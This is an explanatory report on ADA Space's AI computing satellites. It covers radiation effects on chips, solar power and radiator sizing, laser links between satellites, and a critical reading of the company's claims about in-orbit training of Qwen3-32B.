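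A fast particle leaves a trail of electric charge as it passes through a chip. If the trail crosses a memory cell, it can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. This change, called a bit flip, does not damage the chip. Its effect on an AI model depends on which bit flips. In the version of FP8 described above, a weight of 1 becomes 1.125 if its last bit flips, which will rarely matter. If the flip hits the first bit of the exponent (the part that sets the position of the point), the same weight becomes 256. During inference, such a weight can spoil answers until the program reloads the model. During training, the error can spread through the gradients to other weights. If the flip hits an instruction instead, the program may crash.

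Latch-up is more dangerous. The particle's charge switches on an unintended path through the chip from the power supply to ground, and the path keeps conducting after the particle has gone. The current can destroy the chip unless something cuts the power quickly.

Radiation also wears chips out. Over months and years, charge builds up in their insulating layers, making transistors leak current and switch at the wrong voltage until parts of the chip stop working. This is less of a problem for ADA Space's satellites because their design life is short, so their chips do not have to last the 15 years expected of many large communications satellites.

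Engineers have remedies for all of these effects, at a price:

- Shielding, often a few millimetres of aluminium, stops many of the slower particles and so reduces wear. The fastest cosmic rays go straight through, and extra metal adds to the cost of launch.
- Error-correcting memory stores check bits along with the data. The common type can repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two.
- A monitoring circuit can cut the power when it detects the surge of current from a latch-up. The computer then restarts, and a training program continues from its last saved copy.
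- Redundancy means having spare chips, or running the same calculation on several chips and comparing the results. Three chips that vote on every answer deliver the computing power of one.

ADA Space says it protects its core chips against radiation, checks stored data for errors and keeps backups of important parts. Dongfang Tiansuan mentions monitoring and recovery from faults. Neither company has published how often its processors make errors or restart, or whether the nominal figures include spare chips. If the figures do include spares, the usable share is even smaller.

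Two speakers at the Shanghai forum in September argued that tougher chips alone would not solve the problem, according to 胡's report for Yicai. Hu Haiying, who heads the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for small satellites, said that for long-term use in space, engineers have to consider the circuits, the complete computer and the algorithms, as well as protecting a chip designed for use on the ground from radiation. In his view, the field has not settled on one technical approach.

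Dong Chaofeng, who runs partnerships and customer solutions at the chip maker Biren, made a similar argument. He said that hardening components is expensive and slows the development of new versions. He would rather combine some radiation resistance in the chip with fault-tolerant software and spare communication paths, so that the rest of the system provides part of the protection. This approach suits Biren, which sells commercial AI chips, but the economics also support it. AI chips improve so quickly that a processor that spends years in hardening and qualification will be far behind newer ones by the time it flies.

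There is still little evidence from orbit. When the MetaX satellite launched in July, an executive at one of its developers said the mission had verified the GPU's reliability in orbit. Zhejiang Online published this about eleven hours after launch, so the mission could have shown at most that the chip switched on and worked. Group 02 had been in space for six weeks when ADA Space announced its results. Bit flips and restarts could well have occurred in that time, but the coverage gives no count of either. Slow damage to the chips will take years to show.

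## How are the processors powered and cooled?

Solar panels power the processors, and on at least one satellite a pumped liquid loop carries the heat to fold-out radiators. ADA Space has not published the size of the panels or radiators, the output of the solar cells, the coolant or any temperatures. We estimate from basic physics that a 10-kilowatt computer needs about 25 square metres of solar cells and, if the radiator is near room temperature, at least 12 square metres of radiator panel.

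### Why is heat hard to shed in orbit?

A processor turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. On the ground, fans or chilled water carry the heat away, and it ends up in the surrounding air. A satellite is surrounded by vacuum, which insulates it like the gap in a vacuum flask. Metal and liquids can move heat around inside the satellite, but the heat can leave only as radiation, almost all of it infrared.

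*Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of the engineering and economics of computing satellites, treats the heat a satellite must shed as equal to its total electrical power. That total includes pumps, radios and losses in the power supply, so a satellite with 10 kilowatts of processors has to shed somewhat more than 10 kilowatts. Laser beams to other satellites carry away a negligible amount of energy.

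Some Chinese researchers wanted the cooling problem solved before anyone launched satellites. One was Lu Jianhua, a professor at Tsinghua University, who warned against rushing, as 杨 (2026) reported for China Securities Journal in *人工智能与太空算力双向奔赴*. That was in April, six months before ADA Space launched its cooling system to test it in orbit.

### From the chip to the radiator

In a liquid-cooled satellite, heat usually takes this route:

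1. It passes from the chip through a soft thermal pad or paste, which fills the tiny gaps between two hard surfaces, into a metal cold plate.
2. Liquid flows through narrow channels in the cold plate and warms up.
3. A pump pushes the warm liquid through tubes to the radiator panels.
4. The panels warm up and give off infrared light, and the cooler liquid flows back to the chip.

Heat flows only from hotter to colder material, so the chip is always hotter than the radiator, and the temperature drops at each step between them. Liu Yaoqi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology told an industry conference that the softness of the pads, the channels in the cold plate and the reliability of the pump all need a great deal of testing, 杨 reported. The pump is a particular worry because warm liquid does not rise in weightlessness. If the pump stops, the liquid stops flowing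 and the chips soon have to shut down.

Designers disagree about which liquid coolant to use. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), a preliminary design, uses water because it can carry a lot of heat. But water can freeze and burst the tubes, so the design depends on the steady sunlight of a dawn-dusk orbit to keep it liquid. The coolant loop runs inside an aluminium housing a few centimetres thick, which surrounds the electronics and also shields them from radiation.

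*Power generation and radiation refrigeration integrated system for high-power calculation satellite* (Abulimiti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a patent application from a Hangzhou company with no known link to ADA Space. It specifies FC-72 as the coolant, a fluorocarbon liquid that does not conduct electricity, so a leak would not short-circuit the computer. FC-72 also stays liquid below −50°C. The application gives its boiling point as above 100°C, but it boils at about 56°C at normal pressure, so the cooling loop would have to be pressurized or run fairly cool.

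### How large does the radiator have to be?

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a warm surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the area in square metres and T is the temperature in kelvins, measured from absolute zero (300 K is 27°C). The emissivity ε, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits at the same temperature. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup> watts per square metre per K⁴.

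A radiator at 300 K with an emissivity of 0.9 emits 0.9 × 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup> × 300⁴, or about 413 watts per square metre, so shedding 10 kilowatts takes about 24 square metres. Flat panels that radiate from both faces need half that area, for example two panels of two by three metres each.

A hotter panel can be much smaller, because the power grows with the fourth power of the temperature:

| Panel temperature | Power per m² of surface | Surface for 10 kW | Panel with two radiating faces |
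|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 413 W | 24.2 m² | 12.1 m² |
| 325 K (52°C) | 569 W | 17.6 m² | 8.8 m² |
| 350 K (77°C) | 766 W | 13.1 m² | 6.5 m² |
| 385 K (112°C) | 1,121 W | 8.9 m² | 4.5 m² |

*Orbital Data Centers* gives the example of raising the panel's temperature by 10%, from 350 to 385 K (112°C), which shrinks the area needed by a factor of 1.1⁴, or 1.46. But few commercial processors could use the hotter panel, because the chip has to be hotter than the panel and processors typically slow down or switch off at around 100°C.

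These areas are for a panel that faces only dark, empty space. In low orbit, the Earth also heats the panel. If a panel at 500 kilometres has one edge towards the Earth and another towards the Sun, each face absorbs roughly 60 watts of the Earth's infrared light per square metre. At 300 K, the net loss from each face falls from 413 to about 355 watts per square metre, so the area needed to shed 10 kilowatts rises from 12 to 14 square metres.

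Direct sunlight is worse, delivering 1,361 watts per square metre at the Earth's distance from the Sun. A white coating that absorbs 20% of this takes in 272 watts per square metre. In full sunlight, a face at 300 K would have only about 140 watts per square metre left for cooling the computer, a third of its capacity in the dark. Coatings also tend to darken in orbit and absorb more sunlight.

Engineers therefore try to keep radiators edge-on to the Sun. In a dawn-dusk orbit this is fairly easy, since the solar panels can face the Sun while the radiators stand at right angles to them. The radiators also need a clear view of space, and *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) lists solar arrays, antennas and instrument openings among the things that can block it.

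Real radiators fall well short of the ideal figures. Abulimiti and colleagues cite one on the International Space Station that weighs 741 kilograms, unfolds to about 42.5 square metres and sheds 14 kilowatts of heat. It sheds only about 330 watts per square metre of panel, partly because the station runs its radiators colder than 300 K. At the same ratios, a 10-kilowatt radiator would measure about 30 square metres and weigh about 530 kilograms. If ADA Space's satellites are anywhere near the average of 400 kilograms or less that the rocket's capacity suggests, their radiators must be much lighter.

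The water-cooled design in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* sheds about 2 kilowatts from a two-by-three-metre radiator, almost the same per square metre as on the station. The radiator weighs only about 5 kilograms, so five would shed 10 kilowatts and weigh 25 kilograms in total. That is less than a kilogram per square metre, which seems optimistic for a panel with liquid in it. The panel also has to survive dust and debris, since one small hole can drain a loop, and thicker tubes or separate spare loops add weight.

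### How much sunlight does 10 kilowatts take?

Sunlight in Earth orbit delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre, and good solar cells for spacecraft turn about 30% of that into electricity. Cells facing the Sun directly therefore produce about 408 watts per square metre, so 10 kilowatts takes about 25 square metres. Cheaper silicon cells that are 20% efficient would need about 37 square metres. A real satellite needs more in either case, because cells lose output as they age and the rest of the satellite uses electricity too.

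A square metre of good solar cells produces almost exactly as much power as a square metre of radiator sheds at 300 K, so a panel with cells on its sunny side and a radiator on its shaded side can roughly balance the two. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a 16-megawatt satellite made of thousands of such panels, with the chips spread among them so that the cooling needs no moving parts. The radiator side runs at 20 to 30°C and sheds 370 watts per square metre, slightly less than the formula gives for that range.

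Abulimiti and colleagues also put cells and radiator back to back, but they connect the panel to the computer with a pumped loop. The cells get hot because most of the sunlight they absorb becomes heat, so the inventors separate the two sides with five millimetres of aerogel, a very light insulator. If the cells were 60 degrees hotter than the radiator, insulation that only just met the application's limit would still let through about 120 watts per square metre, more than a quarter of what the radiator can shed at 300 K. ADA Space calls its radiators fold-out wings, which suggests they are separate from the solar panels.

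The eight satellites need much less power equipment because they fly in a dawn-dusk orbit. In an ordinary orbit at 500 kilometres, a satellite can spend up to 36 minutes of each 95-minute circuit in the Earth's shadow. Running a 10-kilowatt computer through the shadow would take 6 kilowatt-hours from the batteries, about 15 times a day. The solar panels would have to recharge the batteries while also running the computer, which would require about 39 square metres of panels even if the batteries lost no energy. In a dawn-dusk orbit, 25 square metres is enough for most of the year.

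Eclipses occur only for about three months around one of the solstices, when the Sun is furthest from its usual position at the side of the orbit. At an altitude of 500 kilometres, the longest lasts about 23 minutes.

The launch time suggests the likely eclipse season. Liftoff at 19:40 Beijing time was about 18:20 local solar time at Jiuquan, which fits the dawn-dusk orbit that 温 reported. If the rocket flew south, as rockets from Jiuquan normally do to reach such orbits, the season runs from about early November to early February. Some of the tests published in late November may therefore have run on orbits with up to 20 minutes of shadow. That would still have left about 75 minutes of sunlight per orbit, more than Libra's 45-minute training run needed.

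Not every Star Compute satellite will have this advantage. According to *Proyecto chino “Cómputo Estelar” completa pruebas de entrenamiento de modelos de IA* (Deng and Li, 2026), the full network is also planned to use other sun-synchronous orbits and orbits that stay closer to the equator, at heights of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. Satellites in those orbits will need larger solar panels and batteries to run the same computer, or they will have to pause it in Earth's shadow.

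### What did CAICT confirm about the cooling?

ADA Space reports that CAICT found the 10-kilowatt-class cooling loop and very large fold-out radiators to be working normally in orbit and able to meet the needs of a 10-kilowatt-class computing payload in continuous operation. Both 智通财经's summary of the stock exchange notice and the ACN Newswire press release describe continuous operation only as a capability. Neither reports that a computer ran at 10 kilowatts for hours or days, or gives a temperature or a measured amount of heat.

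The difference matters because a satellite takes time to warm up. With no radiator, a 10-kilowatt computer would warm a 400-kilogram satellite that stores heat about as well as aluminium by one degree every 36 seconds, or by about 76 degrees during Libra's training run. If Libra drew that much power, its radiators must have worked. But if they could shed only 7 kilowatts, the satellite would have warmed by just 23 degrees during the run, which its electronics might well tolerate. A run of this length can therefore succeed with a radiator that is too small for continuous work. Libra's run still looks better than those on Google's prototype, whose length of about 15 minutes Deng and Li attribute to limits on shedding heat.

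Engineers test radiators much more thoroughly on the ground. In *Infrared cage thermal balance test of high-power spacecraft heat pipe radiator*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surrounded a radiator with infrared heaters that imitate the heat it would receive in orbit. They varied the orbital conditions, the pump's flow rate and the outside heat, and tested steady and changing loads.

CAICT could have done part of this in orbit with the satellite's own sensors. The heat a loop carries away equals the mass of liquid flowing per second times the liquid's heat capacity times the temperature drop across the radiator. Water flowing at 0.12 kilograms per second and cooling by 20 degrees would carry away 10 kilowatts. Steady flow and temperature readings from one orbit to the next, with the computer at full load, would show that the system can run continuously. ADA Space may have such data, but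 coverage of the tests does not include them.

The reports do not name the satellite that carries the system either. 智通财经 writes only that Group 02 deployed it. Libra is the obvious candidate, since H100s with the same computing power would draw roughly 6 to 11 kilowatts. On the same basis, a 2-PFLOPS payload from Dongfang Tiansuan would need roughly one kilowatt. About 2.4 square metres of surface at 300 K could radiate that heat, and the outside of the satellite's body might provide that area. Dongfang Tiansuan's statement, carried by 上海科技, mentions a structure designed to conduct heat but no liquid loop, and gives no power figure.

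ADA Space calls the cooling system a breakthrough, which seems too strong a word for 10 kilowatts alone. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in their review, *Thermal Management Technologies for Space Data Centers*, that existing methods have already supported systems of several tens of kilowatts. They expect serious difficulty at hundreds of kilowatts and above, where the radiators and total system weight become the limit. Fitting a 10-kilowatt system onto a fairly small commercial satellite would still be an achievement, and useful to a company that wants to build hundreds of such satellites.

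A cooling loop can also work normally while the chips run below full speed. In the simulations in *Space-CIM* (2026), limited radiator capacity caused severe hot spots in GPUs whose memory sits in separate stacks beside the processor, and the GPUs had to slow down. *Space-CIM* favours a rival type of chip that calculates inside its memory and heats up more evenly. If Libra uses GPUs with separate memory stacks, the temperature at the hottest point of each chip will matter as much as the total heat the radiators can shed.

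*AI Infrastructure in Space* recommends software that predicts the satellite's temperatures and the next eclipse, then delays jobs, lowers the chips' clock speed or switches to a simpler model when necessary. One of its examples is a burst of work just before an eclipse, which might leave the satellite with heat it cannot get rid of. A radiator works better in the shade, though, so the more likely problem during an eclipse is a shortage of electricity for the processors and the pump.

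## How do the satellites exchange data with each other and with the ground?

ADA Space equipped the Group 02 satellites with laser terminals for links to other satellites and to ground stations. It has not published the links' speed or range, or the number of terminals per satellite. No test results for the links had appeared by early December 2026.

### Aiming a laser at a moving satellite

A laser terminal is a small telescope with a laser, a light sensor and a steering system. It encodes data by changing the light's brightness or phase billions of times a second, and the receiving terminal turns the changes back into bits.

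The hard part of a laser link is aiming the beam. A beam spreads by an angle roughly equal to its wavelength divided by the width of the telescope. Infrared light with a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, a common choice, spreads by about 20 microradians from an eight-centimetre telescope, so after 1,000 kilometres the spot is only 20 metres wide. Both satellites are typically moving at 27,000 kilometres per hour, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Lift Off for Space Lasers*.

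Each satellite first calculates from orbit data where the other should be and turns its telescope that way. The prediction is seldom accurate enough to aim a beam whose spot is only 20 metres wide, so one satellite usually sends a wider beam, called a beacon. A beacon that spreads by 750 microradians lights up a patch 750 metres across at the same distance, and the satellite can sweep it in a spiral if the first try misses. When the other satellite detects the beacon, it turns towards the light and sends its own beam back.

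Ground stations can also use laser links. China in Space's *Engineers Achieve One Gigabit Laser Link With Geostationary Satellite* describes a telescope in Yunnan that detected a faint beacon from a satellite 40,740 kilometres away and sent one back. The resulting link lasted three hours.

Once both ends have locked on, small fast mirrors take over the fine aiming. A sensor measures how far the incoming light is off centre, and the mirrors correct the error many times a second. They must also cancel the satellite's own vibrations, whose sources on Group 02 could include the pump in the cooling loop.

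The terminal must also aim ahead of its target. Light takes 6.7 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back. Two satellites on steeply crossing orbits can pass each other at 12 kilometres per second, so the target can move 80 metres in that time, four times the width of the spot.

In 紫牛新闻's *铺设“太空光纤”，新一代通信网催生新产业* (2026), Tan Jun, founder of the terminal maker Haixing Guanglian (氦星光联), compares aiming the laser to threading a needle from more than a thousand kilometres away. A slight error breaks the link. Even so, SpaceX's Starlink network already had more than 5,000 laser terminals in orbit by March 2024, each sending 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), according to Optics & Photonics News.

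### Passing data from satellite to satellite

A single link reaches only the next satellite. To send data further, each satellite reads the address on an incoming block of data and forwards it to a suitable neighbour. This is routing, as on the internet, except that the available links change as the satellites move. The changes are predictable, so an operator can calculate in advance which links will exist at each moment and send every satellite a timetable. If no onward link is available, the satellite has to store the data until one is.

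The delay is small as long as the links stay connected. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, halfway round the world, and each satellite adds a little processing time.

### Why light carries more than radio, and why clouds stop it

The highest possible data rate of a channel is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies the signal occupies, in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. At a ratio of 15, a radio channel one gigahertz wide can carry at most 4 Gbps, while a laser signal 50 gigahertz wide could carry 200 Gbps. Radio operators share a crowded spectrum and seldom get channels that wide, but 50 gigahertz is a tiny part of the frequency range around an infrared laser.

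Laser light also wastes less power than radio because its beam spreads less. A radio wave one centimetre long, sent from a half-metre dish, spreads a thousand times as widely as the laser beam does from its telescope, and covers a patch 20 kilometres across after 1,000 kilometres. Radio links to the ground usually reach one to ten Gbps, while lasers could carry hundreds or even a thousand, according to 科技日报's *我国完成星地激光通信最高速率地面无线实验验证* (2026).

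Laser beams between satellites travel unobstructed, but a beam sent to the ground has to cross the atmosphere. Cloud droplets are several times larger than the wavelength of the laser light, so a thick cloud scatters the beam in all directions. Even in clear air, pockets of warm and cool air bend the light and make it flicker, just as they make stars twinkle. Most radio waves pass through cloud with little loss, though heavy rain weakens those with shorter wavelengths.

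An operator can build ground stations in places with different weather. If each of three stations is cloudy 40% of the time, independently of the others, all three are cloudy only 6.4% of the time. Radio can serve as a backup for urgent messages, which are usually short.

China's best published satellite-to-ground link, a laser link running at 120 Gbps, gives an idea of what is possible. The Aerospace Information Research Institute's *China Hits 120 Gbps in Satellite-to-ground Laser Communications* announced the rate in January 2026, up from 60 Gbps in 2025 and 10 Gbps in 2023. Engineers doubled the 2025 rate with new software on a satellite already in orbit. *速率超百G!我国星地激光通信业务化应用能力迈上新台阶* (胡, Xinhua, 2026) reported that the two ends located each other within seconds, that over 93% of attempts succeeded, and that the longest unbroken contact lasted 108 seconds.

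Xinhua reports 12.656 terabytes of data received, which would take 14 minutes at 120 Gbps. The unit is probably wrong, because 12.656 tera*bits* in 108 seconds comes to 117 Gbps, though the number may instead be a total for several contacts. If the unit is wrong, the true amount is about 1.6 terabytes, which is still 14 times what a satellite sends in 15 minutes at 1 Gbps.

The same institute reached 1,000 Gbps in a test reported in December, but that one used equipment on the ground and no satellite.

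### What do the eight satellites carry?

ADA Space's launch announcement, as relayed by 凤凰网科技, calls the laser payloads "high-speed", though none of the reports cited here defines the term. The announcement also lists an "all-domain laser communication network" among the technologies to test. Deng describes the aim as an interconnected network that would let satellites exchange large amounts of data and perhaps coordinate their computing. According to 都市快报, the eight satellites are also meant to form a network with Group 01.

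The most likely speed for the links between the satellites is probably 100 Gbps or somewhat less. China in Space's *ADA Space Eyes Launching 2,800 AI Satellites* reports that the Group 01 satellites have links of up to 100 Gbps, and a factory that opened in Xi'an in July makes laser terminals for 5 to 100 Gbps, according to 王's *陕西首条星载激光通信智能产线投产* (2026). Faster equipment exists but isn't yet standard. Shanghai's plan for the satellite industry from 2027 to 2030 still lists exceeding 400 Gbps between satellites as a goal, according to 第一财经's *上海：力争实现星间激光通信速率突破400Gbps、单星通信容量达到100Gbps* (2026).

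The number of terminals matters as much as their speed, because a terminal normally serves one partner at a time. According to GMT8 Press, each satellite in a large network links to four neighbours. A satellite in a single chain needs two terminals for its neighbours, a third to communicate with the ground at the same time, and perhaps a fourth for Group 01. Price is unlikely to be the main constraint. Tan says his company has cut the cost of a terminal to a little over 500,000 yuan, about 2% of the average price of a satellite in ADA Space's order book. Weight, power and the need for a clear view past the radiators and solar panels may limit the number of terminals more.

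### Do the orbits allow steady links?

The satellites in Group 02 can exchange data with each other. One rocket launched all eight, presumably into a single orbital plane, and satellites that follow each other around the same orbit stay at almost the same distance and direction from one another.

Eight satellites are too few to form a closed ring at 500 kilometres. Spaced evenly, each would be about 5,260 kilometres from the next, and the straight line between them would pass through the Earth. To keep the beams at least 100 kilometres above the ground, a ring of eight would have to orbit above roughly 630 kilometres. Twelve satellites, the size of Group 01, could easily form a ring at 500 kilometres.

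If the orbit is that low, ADA Space can fly the eight satellites in a string instead. If they were 1,000 kilometres apart, the last would pass over a ground station about 15 minutes after the first, so the string would be in contact for about 25 minutes rather than ten. There would then be a long gap before the string passed over the station again.

Links between the two groups look much harder. ADA Space says all 12 Group 01 satellites share one orbital plane, but that plane is probably not close to Group 02's. Group 01 lifted off from Jiuquan shortly after noon Beijing time, and Group 02 at 19:40. If both groups are in sun-synchronous orbits and both rockets flew south, the gap of about seven and a half hours puts their planes some 110 degrees apart, and they will stay at that angle.

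The planes would then cross only at high latitudes. With both groups at 500 kilometres, a satellite from one group could have a line of sight to a satellite from the other for at most about 13 minutes around each crossing, twice per orbit. Many pairs would have less time and some would have none, depending on when each satellite reaches the crossing. The two groups could still form a network, but the satellites would have to keep switching links or send their data through a ground station. If Group 01 is in another kind of orbit, the angle between the planes will drift over the months, and the contact times will change too.

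### The two Lanta satellites are a separate project

Guangchuan-03 and 04, the other two satellites on the October rocket, also test laser links but are not part of Star Compute. They belong to Lanta Intelligence, a subsidiary of the rocket maker LandSpace, according to 东方财富网's *朱雀二号一箭十星！国星宇航“星算”计划8颗卫星成功入轨* (2026). 都市快报 describes them as a test of the "highway" for space computing, but none of the launch reports mentions a plan to link them to ADA Space's satellites.

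The two satellites carry a laser terminal with a wide telescope, a compact on-board processor, a new type of solar array, and a module that combines the laser link with routing. The module matters most for computing networks, because a fast link is of limited use if the satellite can't sort and forward data at the same speed. LandSpace wants to offer more than launches to customers building satellite internet networks.

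Their predecessors, Guangchuan-01 and 02, were launched in November 2024. On 18 March 2025 they exchanged data at 400 Gbps over 640 kilometres, according to *China Pioneers High-Speed Laser Links in Orbit between satellites* (2025), a blog post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. They later sent data by laser from one satellite to the other and then by microwave to the ground, 都市快报 reports. Clouds don't block the microwave link, but it limits the speed of the whole route.

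The quoted article attributes these satellites to Laser Starcom, a Beijing company founded in 2020, but Deng and Yicai Global attribute them to Lanta. One company may have supplied the laser terminals and the other the satellites.

The 400 Gbps rate also depends on distance. The light a telescope collects falls with the square of the distance, so satellites 3,560 kilometres apart, as they would be in an evenly spaced ring of 12, would receive about a thirtieth as much light as Guangchuan-01 and 02 did. They would need larger telescopes, stronger lasers or a lower data rate.

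### Could several satellites train one model?

To train one model on several satellites, an operator can give each satellite a full copy of the model and different data. After each round, the satellites exchange their gradients and average them, so every copy changes in the same way. Qwen3-32B, the model in Libra's training test, has 32.8 billion weights. At 16 bits per gradient, a full set takes up 65.6 gigabytes, or about 525 gigabits.

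| Link speed | Time to send one set of gradients |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 8.7 minutes |
| 10 Gbps | 52 seconds |
| 100 Gbps | 5.2 seconds |
| 400 Gbps | 1.3 seconds |

The gradient exchange happens after every training round, and a run can have many thousands of rounds. Inside an Nvidia H100 server, a chip can send the same gradients in about 0.15 seconds.

Suppose Libra works with the six satellites that have 2-PFLOPS payloads, all seven reach 30% of their nominal computing power, and each round covers a million tokens. Libra alone would need about 20.5 seconds for the arithmetic, and the seven together would need 14.9 seconds. But with the usual ring method of averaging gradients, each satellite sends 1.7 sets of gradients, which takes 9 seconds at 100 Gbps. The round would then take 23.9 seconds, longer than on Libra alone. At 400 Gbps, it would take 17.2 seconds.

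Engineers can reduce the loss by sending gradients while the processors are still working, compressing them, or exchanging them only once every few dozen rounds. Less frequent exchange lets the copies drift apart, which can make training less effective. Memory is another problem, because training a full copy usually takes about 512 gigabytes and the smaller payloads may have far less.

An operator could instead put some of the model's layers on each satellite. The satellites then pass on only intermediate results, which for Qwen3-32B come to about 10 kilobytes per token at each boundary. Sending the results for a million tokens takes 0.8 seconds in each direction at 100 Gbps. However, one broken link stops the whole run.

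Running a trained model puts much less load on the network than training one. A question and its answer take up a few kilobytes, and even a one-gigabyte image crosses a 100 Gbps link in less than a tenth of a second. For this work, a link's availability matters more than its speed.

### No published results for the laser network

According to 智通财经's summary, the three results in ADA Space's notice of 25 November cover computing power, cooling and training. None concerns a laser link. Libra trained the model by itself, so the training test provides no evidence about the network either.

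This doesn't mean that the links have failed, since the satellites had been in orbit for only six weeks and may still have been moving into position, and 界面新闻 calls the data a "first batch". Even so, one successful link between two of the eight would have been worth reporting as a fourth item, and Zhejiang Lab has already reported a network of six Group 01 satellites.

Dong Chaofeng of Biren said in September that most computers in orbit still worked alone and that clusters were two to three years away. He saw data transfer as a large part of the problem. According to 胡's report for Yicai, he said the industry must solve data transfer before it can run space computing as a business, and that companies were still exploring laser networking. His estimate would put clusters in late 2028 or 2029, while ADA Space plans to start selling computing services from its network in 2028.

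## What AI work have the satellites done in orbit?

ADA Space published two AI results from Group 02 in late November 2026, and Libra apparently produced both. The satellite passed a test of training and inference with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and it trained a model for 45 minutes and 33 seconds within one orbit. Neither result covers the cameras or any work for users on the ground.

### Did Libra train all of Qwen3-32B?

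智通财经's summary of the stock exchange notice lists two separate results. In one, a 32-PFLOPS satellite completed a check of "training and inference services" for Qwen3-32B. In the other, Group 02 ran full-parameter training continuously for 45 minutes and 33 seconds, during which the loss (the model's error) fell steadily.

Full-parameter training updates all of a model's weights. ADA Space uses the term only for the 45-minute run, and it does not name the model in that run. Its statements therefore establish that Libra trained Qwen3-32B, but not that it updated every weight. Engineers often train large models by freezing the original weights and adjusting a small added set, called an adapter, and that could have been enough to pass the check.

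The press coverage does not identify the model that Libra trained for 45 minutes. Deng and Li call it only "an AI model". 界面新闻 comes closest to linking that run to the check with Qwen3-32B. It describes full-parameter training of a medium-sized or larger model as a long-standing difficulty in orbit, reports the check, and concludes that ADA Space has completed the whole training loop.

Qwen3-32B is still a reasonable guess for the model that received 45 minutes of full-parameter training. It was already on board, and the press release from ACN Newswire ranks it among the largest models anyone has trained in orbit. But full-parameter training on a model of that size would have been the company's best result, and it is odd that a release about world records mentions the model and the 45 minutes separately. The earlier estimate that Libra needed about 512 gigabytes of memory assumed that both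 results came from the same training run. If they didn't, Libra may have much less.

The press release and the Chinese report on 东方财富网 both name Libra as the satellite that did the 45-minute run, though 智通财经's summary does not name the satellite. The Chinese wording gives 45 minutes and 33 seconds as a "total" duration, which could mean several stretches added together, but the word "continuous" makes that unlikely.

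### What happens in one round of training?

A model with a single weight is enough to show the loop. Suppose it multiplies its input by a weight of 3, and the training data contain one example, with an input of 2 and a right answer of 10.

1. In the forward pass, the model calculates 3 × 2 = 6. The program then measures the loss, here the square of the error: (6 − 10)² = 16.
2. In the backward pass, the program works back from the loss to the weight and calculates the gradient, 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the loss.
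3. In the weight update, the program moves the weight against the gradient by a small fraction of its size. At 1%, the weight rises from 3 to 3.16.

The next forward pass gives 6.32, and the loss falls to about 13.5. A large model goes through the same steps with billions of weights at once.

A language model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. If the model gave that token a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39. A model with random weights, guessing evenly among 150,000 tokens, has a loss of 11.9. Its loss drops quickly at first, because the model soon learns which tokens are common. A finished model such as Qwen3-32B starts with a much lower loss and has less room to improve.

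ADA Space gives no values for the loss, so its "steady decline" could be a fall from 11.9 to 6 or from 1.39 to 1.35. The decline is still useful evidence that the training loop worked, because faulty memory, wrong gradients or a bad connection between chips would often make the loss jump around, stop falling or turn into a meaningless number.

Deng and Li go further and write that the decline shows effective learning. Showing that would take another test, because a model that sees the same few texts repeatedly can memorize them without getting better at anything else. Engineers normally check for this with data kept out of training, but none of the published accounts includes such a result.

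### Would Qwen3-32B fit into Libra's memory?

The earlier estimate used 16 bytes per weight. With a standard optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights, they add up as follows for Qwen3-32B's 32.8 billion weights:

| What the processor has to hold | Bytes per weight | Total for Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a 16-bit format | 2 | 66 GB |
| Gradients in a 16-bit format | 2 | 66 GB |
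| A more precise copy of the weights | 4 | 131 GB |
| Running average of the gradients | 4 | 131 GB |
| Running average of the squared gradients | 4 | 131 GB |
| Sum | 16 | 525 GB |

The program also has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. The memory they take depends mainly on the batch size, the amount of data in each round.

A computer with Libra's nominal speed could have this much memory. Sixteen Nvidia H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, and eight have 640. The full-parameter training of Qwen3-32B is therefore plausible on either reading of the 32 PFLOPS figure, if Libra's chips have as much memory for their speed as Nvidia's do.

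Lighter training methods need far less memory. Storing the optimizer's two running averages in eight bits reduces the total to about 328 gigabytes. Training an adapter with, say, 134 million weights for Qwen3-32B would take about 68 gigabytes, including the frozen model. Full-parameter training of the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion weights, takes only about 10 gigabytes.

### How much training fits into 45 minutes?

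By the formula given earlier, 2,733 seconds at 30% of Libra's nominal speed is about 2.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, equivalent to about 130 million tokens for Qwen3-32B.

That is roughly 100 million English words, or a thousand long novels. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, some 270,000 times as many. Libra would need 23 years of nonstop work at the same speed to repeat that training, far longer than its design life, so one satellite of this kind can't produce a large language model from scratch.

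Libra could adapt an existing model, though. Ten thousand sample questions and answers, each 500 tokens long, come to 5 million tokens, which Libra could process in less than two minutes at the assumed speed. It could also train a small model from scratch. By the common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight, the run included enough computation to train a language model with around 470 million weights. Training of this size would suit a model that sorts images or monitors the satellite's instruments for faults.

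This range of possibilities is wide because ADA Space has left out nearly everything an engineer would need to judge the run:

| Missing information | What it would tell us |
|---|---|
| The model and its starting weights | Whether Libra adapted a finished model or trained a new one |
| The training data | Whether the model learned from text sent up from Earth or from data collected in orbit |
| Batch size and number of steps | How much arithmetic Libra did, once we know the model |
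| Loss at the start and end | How much the model improved |
| A score on data kept out of training | Whether the model learned or only memorized |
| Number format | Which peak speed applies |
| Measured speed and electrical power | How much of the 32 PFLOPS is usable |

With a batch of a million tokens, for example, Qwen3-32B would have completed only about 130 steps. A much smaller model could have completed thousands, and the public description is consistent with either.

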